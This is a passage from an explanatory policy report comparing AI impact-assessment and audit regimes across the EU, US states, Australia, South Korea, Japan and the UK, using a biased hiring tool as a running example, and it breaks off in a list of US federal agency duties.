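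In China, a provider must register a public generative AI service before launch if the service could influence public opinion. The national standard with the 4,000-item samples is formally only a recommendation, but it shows providers what regulators expect. China's personal data law also requires an organisation to assess the effects on people's rights before it makes automated decisions with personal data, and to keep the report for at least three years. A Chinese employer using the hiring tool would therefore need an impact assessment, while an ordinary private employer in the EU would not need the one in Article 27.

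### The EU's new timetable

The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* traces how this schedule was changed, from the European Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to a political deal on 7 May 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

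| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on combining the Act with product safety law |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring systems after launch |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for listed uses, such as employment, education and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
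| 2 August 2030 | Public authorities' older systems must comply |

The European Union exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of the hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the unchanged tool to other private employers for years. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

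The exemption gives providers a reason not to fix flaws in software that learns from data. A provider that discovers in 2028 that its tool rejects too many qualified women may want to redesign it, but a significant change would make the tool subject to all the high-risk duties, so leaving it alone would be cheaper. Discrimination law would still give the provider's customers a reason to want the change, if they knew about the problem.

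Under the Act, a provider that fails to review its data can also be fined €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the Act sets no such fine for a deployer that fails to do an impact assessment under Article 27. National governments have to set that penalty, which could be severe in one country and trivial in another. The 2026 amendments fill this gap only for companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, mainly those that build both a general-purpose model and the finished system.

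### Was the delay justified?

The European Union's official reasons for proposing to delay its high-risk AI rules are that the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Providers would have had to comply before the details of compliance were settled, which lawmakers expected to raise costs. There was also lobbying, and Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech*, linked the proposal to pushback from large technology companies.

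In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep other delays short. Lawmakers still postponed the main high-risk requirements together.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by nine civil society groups, makes the stronger objection that people already affected by AI in workplaces, policing, migration and public services will go without the Act's safeguards for longer. The groups also complain that the Commission reopened the law without doing a proper impact assessment, and that companies will now treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) had used nearly the same arguments to urge Parliament and the member states to reject the agreement.

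Others think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly provided more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) describes complaints from businesses that the EU's wider effort to cut regulation is too slow, costly and complicated.

The missing standards are a good reason to delay the provider's duties, particularly the data review in Article 10, whose wording leaves much open to interpretation, but a weaker reason to delay the impact assessment. A benefits agency doesn't need a European standard to write down whether a high rank stops someone's payments, and Dutch public bodies have had a method for human rights assessments since 2021. Agencies would have had less information from providers, but they could have started with what they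 knew. Lawmakers could have kept an early date for public bodies and let them fill in the technical parts later.

The public will also see less than it would have under the original Act. A provider that uses the "filter" to exempt its product must still register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will see only which exception the provider claimed. Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the database is late and that the amendments have made it unclear when companies must start registering.

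### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and healthcare, to assess each system's impact every year, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the start to June 2026, then repealed these duties before anyone had to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

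The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains what a company will owe someone whose application it rejects with the help of a covered tool:

- Before the decision, a clear notice that it uses such a tool. A prominent public notice or a link is enough.
- Within 30 days of the rejection, an explanation of the decision and of the tool's part in it.
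- On request, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The rules for the review are good. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's output. The reviewer must look at the available primary evidence and may not simply defer to the tool.

Developers have to tell their customers about the categories of training data, known limitations and harmful uses. They don't have to test for bias.

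Supporters of the repeal mostly objected to the old law's cost and complexity. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the 2024 law. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He said he had wanted to prevent discrimination without hurting a useful technology. The old law also faced legal pressure from Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued in April 2026, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case.

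In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects to the loss of the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty to avoid discrimination. It points out that many likely users of these tools are exempt, and that individuals can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

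The 2024 law already included notices, reasons for rejections, corrections and appeals. The legislature kept a version of these and removed most of the rest, so the change was not the trade of assessments for individual rights that people often describe.

The hiring tool rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Under the new law, this gap could go unnoticed even if every rejected applicant received an accurate explanation, because no applicant sees the other files. If one in ten of the 176 qualified women it rejected asks for a review and reviewers decide every case correctly, about 18 will get an interview, leaving about 158 without one.

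The old law might not have helped them much either. Companies would have assessed themselves and kept the results private, though the attorney general could at least have asked for them. Now a company that never compared its treatment of men and women may have nothing to hand over.

Colorado's general privacy law still requires assessments for some kinds of profiling that could treat consumers unfairly. But it doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants, so it doesn't require an assessment of the hiring tool.

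### California keeps them

California's privacy rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, adopted by the state's privacy agency, require many businesses to complete a "risk assessment", an impact assessment centred on privacy. Triggers include selling personal data, training certain automated systems on it, and using automated technology for a significant decision about work, housing, education, healthcare or lending.

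The business must state a specific purpose; "improving our services" is too vague. It must also describe the data it will use, the logic of the tool, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards, and record who approved the decision to go ahead. It must finish the assessment before starting the activity, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of an important change. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way.

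From April 2028, companies must also send the agency a summary of their assessments, and an executive must state under penalty of perjury that the company did them. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, but the public can't read them. The perjury rule should discourage companies from claiming assessments they never did, but it doesn't ensure that the assessments are good.

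Under the rules, a business should restrict or stop an activity whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the business itself does the weighing. It may count unlawful discrimination among the harms, but it doesn't have to measure selection rates or error rates. Separate California employment rules give employers some incentive to do so, because an employer accused of discrimination can point to its bias tests, and a court can consider how good they were.

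California's rules on automated decisions apply more narrowly than Colorado's. In California, the technology must replace or nearly replace human decision-making. If recruiters understand the tool's ranking, consider other information and have the power to reject its advice, the rules don't cover the tool. Colorado covers any tool that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice from a ranked list would therefore owe applicants notices in Colorado but might avoid California's rules on automated decisions. If its recruiters spend ten seconds on each file, the employer would find it hard to show that they actually review them, as California requires.

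### Australia's assessment for government

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, covering both private companies and public bodies. AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries* lists the three options the government considered: adding the guardrails to existing laws, passing a framework law, or writing a separate AI Act. On 2 December 2025 the government chose none of them and published a National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws, guidance and a new AI safety institute.

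Australian government agencies face more specific demands. In June 2024, the federal, state and territory governments agreed a national framework for AI assurance. It turns the country's eight AI ethics principles, such as fairness, reliability and contestability, into practices for public servants. For fairness, an agency should define fairness for the particular use, check it against discrimination law and look at the quality of its data. For reliability, it should run pilots, monitor the system and be ready to switch it off. The framework also covers what agencies need in place before they start any project, including clear responsibility, good data management and suitable purchasing contracts.

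Each government decides how to apply the framework, so it provides common terms more than binding rules. New South Wales had already required its agencies to assess AI projects since 2022. The federal government made impact assessments compulsory in the second version of its government AI policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies got a year to start assessing new uses and a few months longer for existing ones. The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

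An agency first decides whether an AI use is in scope, for instance because it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence an administrative decision, or would deal with the public without a human checking its output. Staff then rate the likelihood and severity of risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy and people losing access to services. If every rating is low, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they complete the longer assessment, which covers data quality, testing, monitoring, legal advice, explanations and appeals. High-risk uses need senior oversight, and the agency must report them to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy.

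This avoids one of the problems with the Canadian score, because a single serious risk is enough to require the full assessment. But the ratings depend more on judgement. Two teams could easily disagree on whether discrimination is "unlikely" or "possible", and the team that wants to launch the tool does the rating.

Australia also publishes less. Each agency must publish a general statement about how it uses AI, but not its assessments, so outsiders can't check them for careless answers.

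Australia's policy may not cover systems like the one behind the Robodebt scandal, in which the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The system spread their yearly income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. This simple arithmetic would probably not count as AI under the policy, but Canada's directive would have covered it.

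### South Korea's duty to make an effort

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending, transport, schools and public services. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, providers can identify these systems themselves or through the government.

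The provider of a high-impact system must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. It must also be able to explain the system's results, as far as technically possible, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data. That overview could help someone begin a bias review, but the provider can write it without checking the data for bias.

The impact assessment is a softer duty. Companies need only "make efforts" to do one, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported when the detailed rules were still a draft. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft's list of what an assessment should contain included the people affected, the rights at stake, and the social and economic effects. CCIA (2025), a technology industry lobby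 group, called the assessment requirements a serious concern.

The best reason to do an assessment may be to help win government contracts, because public bodies must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed.

South Korea's penalties create little pressure to comply. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists fines of up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI or appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection, but none for skipping the impact assessment. The government has also suspended most fines and investigations for at least a year, although the International Trade Administration, a US agency, notes an exception for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the science ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory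 moratorium".

A bigger problem is which companies South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates. Critics cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* objected that hospitals, employers and banks would count only as "users" of AI, with no duty even to explain how they use it. An employer that rents a hiring tool would have no duties to its applicants under the Act, even though it decides whether to hire them. The Act therefore places its duties on the provider, much as the EU does, but it lacks the EU's separate duties for deployers.

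The uncertainty has continued since the Act took effect. In July, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) described industry doubts about how to tell whether a system is high-impact. In November, 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported that a Korean lawyer still thought it unclear who owed which duties. That month, the national AI strategy committee decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

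### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give advice or guidance. The Act contains no fines and does not require impact assessments, system evaluations or training-data bias reviews. Separate business guidelines recommend assessing risks, testing systems and looking for bias in data.

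Japanese ministries have somewhat firmer instructions for generative AI. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, and staff decide whether a planned use is high-risk by looking at who will use it, what task it does, what data it handles and whether a person checks the output. Advisers outside the ministry can then comment on difficult cases. These instructions would not cover the fraud-ranking tool, because it ranks claims and doesn't generate anything.

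Japan can still find and publicise a bad system, and public embarrassment may matter to a large company, but it would matter less to a small provider that few people have heard of. Someone denied a job would have to rely on ordinary Japanese law.

### Can one assessment satisfy several countries?

A firm that sells the hiring tool in Germany, California and South Korea can use much of the same assessment in all three. Regulators in each place want to know what the tool is for, what data it uses, what could go wrong and what safeguards it has. A well-documented test with separate error rates for different groups would also be useful in all three.

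Some laws already reduce duplication between regimes. In the EU, a deployer can copy parts of its data protection assessment into the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act. California accepts an assessment written for another law if it contains everything the California rules require. The European Commission can also limit duties under the AI Act for products that have their own safety rules, where those rules protect people at least as well.

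The parts about people are harder to reuse. A test in California may compare racial categories that mean little in Germany, and its results come from Californian applicants. The appeal process also differs. The employer has to do the assessment in California, while the provider will do most of the checking in Germany. A sensible file would therefore have a common technical part and a local part written by someone in each country.

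Governments could make more formal arrangements. Trade agreements often let a laboratory in one country test a product against another country's rules, which saves the manufacturer from paying for two laboratories. The AI Act allows the same for testing bodies in countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU. Such an agreement recognises the testing body but not the other country's rules, so a Canadian laboratory would still have to apply European requirements.

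Accepting another country's rules as good enough would save companies more but be risky while the rules differ so much. If the EU accepted any impact assessment valid in South Korea, it would be accepting a document that South Korean law only requires companies to try to produce.

International standards and "crosswalks" are a more modest option. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks. Singapore and the United States made one for AI Verify and the main US risk management framework, and Japan has worked on one for its business guidelines. A firm that follows one framework can use a crosswalk to see how much of the work for the other it has already done. A crosswalk has no legal force, and matched requirements, such as "test for bias", can call for quite different tests.

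### Countries with few assessors

All this assumes that competent people are available to do the checking. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. They described tests designed for other societies and shortages of money, trained people and computing power.

A bias benchmark made for one country can be hard to reuse in another. BBQ, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, doesn't cover caste, a major source of discrimination in India, so researchers there couldn't just translate it. Before testing a model, they removed, changed and added question templates by hand, had people check that the new ones made sense in India, translated the templates into seven languages, checked the translations, and worked out new measures.

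Seven languages is also far from enough, since India has 22 official ones. Testing 300 cases in each would produce 6,600 answers to judge. At five minutes per answer, that is 550 hours of work for people who can read the language and recognise an insult or a stereotype in it. Software can help mark the answers, but it may be weakest in the same languages.

Many of the people Dias interviewed saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle, and according to one study she cites, 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States. This lack matters more for building models and running very large tests than for checking whether a rented model summarises letters in Tamil properly. A benefits agency could run a few hundred letters through the model without owning a data centre, though access to commercial models for larger tests can cost thousands of dollars. The agency is more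 likely to run short of people who can judge the summaries.

Copying a foreign law won't produce the experts needed to review the assessments it requires. According to the AI Policy Observatory, Brazil and Colombia were both considering bills in mid-2025 that borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act and required impact assessments for high-risk systems. Brazilian critics objected that the European law depends on many other European laws that Brazil doesn't have. A country with only a handful of experts could end up assigning all of them to read assessments of low-value systems.

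Dias recommends that governments begin with the risks that matter most locally, invest in skills, and share resources with other countries. A government with little money would probably do best to start with impact assessments, because their most important questions can be answered without computers. Officials could first assess the few systems used to decide who gets food, money or medical care.

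Testing is easier to share. Countries that use the same language could build one set of test questions and keep part of it secret, so that developers can't train their models on those answers. Small agencies could buy software together and require in the contract that the provider pay for tests in local languages. A single poor country has little power over a large AI company, but a group of them can bring enough business to have some influence. Each country would still need to test the finished system on its own cases, because benefit rules may differ greatly between countries that share a language.

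## Who does the checking, and how independent are they?

In most of the countries compared so far, the organisation that sells or uses a system also checks it. Outside checkers usually depend on that organisation for fees, information or both.

| Checker | Who pays | Access | Standard applied | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that builds or uses the system | Its own organisation | Everything the team has | The law or company policy | Managers, and regulators that ask |
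| Another department | The same organisation | Most things, if colleagues cooperate | Company policy | Senior managers |
| Paid outside auditor | The organisation under audit | Whatever the contract or law allows | Whatever the contract or law names | The client, unless a law requires publication |
| Accredited certifier | The organisation seeking the certificate | Staff and records within the certificate's scope | A published standard | The certificate is public, but the full report goes to the client |
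| Public body | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees from companies | What the law lets it demand or the company volunteers | The law or its own methods | The public body, which may publish some of it |

The people who built a hiring tool have its code, data and test records, but they are also under pressure to meet a launch date. Reviewers from another department feel less of that pressure. Still, both teams answer to the same executives, so a check by either is a first-party check in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

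An outside auditor has no product to launch but may want the company to hire it again, and Canada's guide for peer reviewers treats payment as a possible conflict of interest. Public bodies don't depend on companies for contracts, but government institutes that test unreleased models still rely on developers for access. When a public body checks its own system, as DWP did with its fraud model, that is a self-assessment, just as it would be for a company.

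### What EU providers may check themselves

From December 2027, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system for a listed use on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act, gives different rules for three groups of systems:

- For listed uses such as employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration, the provider does the assessment itself.
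- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may do it alone only if it has fully applied the official European standards, or substitute rules from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved for the work.
- For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body.

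The providers of the hiring tool and the benefits tool would therefore check their own products. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so these rules would not have required an outside assessment.

The rule for biometrics, oddly, makes outside scrutiny optional once the standards are published. Until then, a provider of facial recognition must use a notified body. Afterwards it can apply the standards and check its own system, although a detailed standard does give it something definite to check against. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the regulator takes the place of the notified body.

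The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps a provider follows when it assesses itself. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system also meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. None of these steps requires new tests, so the provider can rely on those it ran during development.

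According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the same management system and documentation, then keeps the provider under surveillance. It has much stronger powers than most paid auditors. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, demand more tests, or run its own if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can inspect the model itself. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

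### What the declaration certifies

In each case the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The declaration is the provider's own statement that it has met the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider files a copy in the EU database, but the supporting technical documentation stays private. Buyers can recognise an outside assessment by the notified body's number next to the CE mark.

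The Act sets no maximum gap in error rates. The hiring tool misses a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, but its provider could still sign the declaration if it judged the tool's accuracy appropriate and the measures against bias sufficient. A regulator could later disagree. The declaration also doesn't cover how the employer uses the tool, such as letting recruiters reconsider only the men it rejects.

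A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies to take over.

It is unclear whether enough assessment bodies will be ready in time. The European Union said it amended the AI Act partly because national conformity assessment systems were being set up slowly. Under the amendments, bodies that already test products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This temporary power expires about six months before the duties for those products begin, so the bodies will need full designation under the AI Act by then.

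### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK has no equivalent of the EU procedure and relies on a voluntary market for outside checks. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, employing about 12,500 people. They contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if more organisations adopt AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Only a small share of these companies are independent third-party firms.

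Customers have trouble telling good assurance from bad. People can earn certificates in AI assurance, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. The government also says that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics, but that overstates what the World Privacy Forum's survey found.

Assurance firms also struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and the industry they are checking. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or not practical enough.

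Auditors often can't get the information they need. Some clients want to protect trade secrets or put commercial work first, and others are unaware of the risks their systems pose. Clients who don't know what an auditor needs may also fear handing over too much. One technical solution is a secure environment that lets an auditor examine a system without taking anything away. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

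The government considered three ways to raise quality:

- Professionalisation: certify or register individual practitioners who have the right skills.
- Process certification: give a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's way of doing bias audits.
- Accreditation: approve firms that show they are competent.

It chose to start with professionalisation, mainly because it thought the market too immature for the other two options, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms. Certifying a method can be slow and expensive. Under one international cybersecurity scheme, certification took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client, and a fixed method would be hard to update. Accreditation needs standards to assess firms against, and few exist. By contrast, professional bodies were already calling for a register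 of practitioners, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model for one.

Professionalisation is a reasonable first step, but some of the objections to the other options apply to it too. The government worried that certifying methods would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, but deciding what a certified auditor should know requires much the same consensus. Professionalisation also does little about the influence of payment, since a well-qualified auditor can be just as keen to keep a client. A code of ethics might help if auditors who broke it lost their certification, but the planned code is voluntary.

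### What the plan had delivered by late 2026

The consortium meant to build the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are the code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. Auditing is likely to be the first specialism with its own certification.

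All three were still in progress when techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced a meeting for 28 September. The £11 million innovation fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026, but the meeting was to discuss what it should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the fund had probably not paid for any new tools yet. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common measures, so that customers can compare one firm's findings with another's.

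techUK is a trade association for technology companies, and it leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Companies that build and buy AI will therefore advise on how much they should have to show their auditors. Their involvement may make them more willing to follow the result, but it also gives them a chance to keep the list short.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The UK was further along in accrediting firms that certify how organisations manage AI. These firms certify against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, monitors its systems, audits itself and corrects problems. A certifier interviews staff and checks a sample of records, then returns every year and carries out a full renewal after three years.

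The certificate gives a buyer evidence that the supplier has procedures for complaints and software changes, and that staff followed them in the cases the certifier looked at.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a particular tool is fair or accurate, because the standard sets no limits on error rates or on differences between groups. Suppose a hiring tool's provider measures the gap between men and women, records it as a risk, and has a manager approve a plan to review it next year. That could count as good management under the standard even while the tool keeps rejecting qualified women. The certificate may also cover only part of a company. A firm could have the office that makes its chatbot certified and sell a hiring tool made by an uncertified office.

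Accreditation adds a check on the certifier. UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems, and sends its own assessors to watch them work. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI and LRQA, were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more were in progress. Accreditation is voluntary, so unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, and buyers have reason to look up who issued one.

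UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the supplier's management, and the supplier tests the tool. All three can do their jobs properly without anyone outside the supplier running the tool. A customer worried about bias would need to buy a separate service, such as BSI's testing of algorithms and datasets. The certificate also does not give a supplier the legal presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a different quality management standard for that purpose.

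### A framework for outside assurance, and its first trials

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the two kinds of check in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their process covers both how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out. The assessor identifies who was responsible at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice for each part of the work, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and the outcome. An organisation can use the description of the next level up as advice on how to improve.

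The report ends with one of four overall grades. The lowest means the auditor didn't have enough access to do the evaluation. Other auditors should copy this, because a company that withholds its data would then get a visibly bad result instead of a short report with few findings.

The researchers tried the process on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four people at the firm and learned that executives had pushed for the project to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An outside assessor who had asked the intended users at the start whether they wanted the tool could have saved the firm the cost of building it.

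The second tool, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Three successive teams had worked on it, so some knowledge had been lost. One of the agency's staff wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The same person found many of the questions too technical and thought people seeking housing might not understand them at all. Nobody seeking housing took part in the trial.

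These findings support starting early, before people leave and money is spent. They are much weaker evidence on whether outsiders can judge a finished system. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documentation for either tool, so the trials tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes. They also used the first case to design the grid, so that case is a weak test of it. To find out whether the process improves systems, researchers would have to follow organisations that use it and others that don't.

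Six experts also commented on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it sound and usable, although the researchers had recruited all six through their own contacts. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Funding for the research came partly from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, and partly from the US government's standards institute.

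The paper also uses "third-party" loosely, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department. A buyer who sees the term in a report should check which organisation the assessor works for.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

A law can require companies to hire an auditor if they won't do so voluntarily, as New York City does for some hiring tools. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Starting in 2028, the law requires yearly audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

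Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest and have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of the kind of models it audits.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor that also earns consulting fees from the developer would have one. US law on financial audits is stricter. Since 2002 it has banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to public companies whose accounts they audit. It has also required the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, whereas Illinois has no rule on rotation.

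The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. This protects secrets that other countries or competitors would want, but makes it harder for an auditor to document a disputed finding.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties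 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, in which the developer sets the level of capability it considers dangerous and explains how it will respond. The auditor also reports whether the developer complied with the Act's other duties. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the chosen level is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report.

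The audit also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that led thousands of employers to turn away qualified women would be outside its scope.

### Who should choose the auditor?

There is good evidence from outside AI that auditors skew their findings in favor of the companies that hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements.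 Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the quality of an AI company's internal controls. But an outsider can repeat a test of a hiring tool if the provider keeps the version that was tested and the data used.

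Having public bodies do all the checking would avoid the commercial conflict, but they don't have the staff. In the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers called for the AI Office to get enough permanent specialists, subject to the budget. Private assurance firms in the UK already struggle to recruit, and a regulator would be competing for the same few people, probably with lower salaries. Regulators can also have mixed motives. The British department behind the assurance roadmap wants rapid adoption and a bigger assurance industry as well as trustworthy AI.

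A regulator can do a lot with a small team if it chooses the auditors and repeats a sample of their work. If it repeats one audit in 20, chosen at random, and an auditor falsifies 20 reports, the regulator has a 64% chance of rechecking at least one. If auditors lost their licences for a false report, few would take that risk for a single client.

The EU has adopted part of this approach for the small group of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment of these systems. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body that the provider pays but doesn't hire. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. Under the ordinary procedure for biometric systems, most providers can choose any notified body, including one with a reputation for leniency.

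Investors and insurers could also hire the checkers. techUK reports that some investors now require assurance evidence before putting money into a company, and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. An insurer has good reason to want an honest report, because it pays if the system causes an expensive accident or lawsuit. It has less reason to care about harms that don't lead to claims, such as when a qualified woman is denied an interview but never learns why and so never sues.

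## Do organisations carry out the checks that rules require?

A required check takes place only if an organisation decides that the rule covers its system and then does the work. Many of the rules compared so far can't yet provide evidence of whether organisations do this, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, Colorado has repealed its own, and South Korea has suspended most fines. More evidence is available from the US federal government, whose agencies had to comply by April 2026, and from New York City, where a law on hiring tools has been in force since July 2023.

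### What US federal agencies have to do

Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to jobs, credit and public services. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

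The memo also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting fraud against government services. A federal version of the benefits tool would be on the list. An agency can still decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, but an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

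For each high-impact use, the agency has to:

1. test the system before launch, in a way that reflects real conditions;
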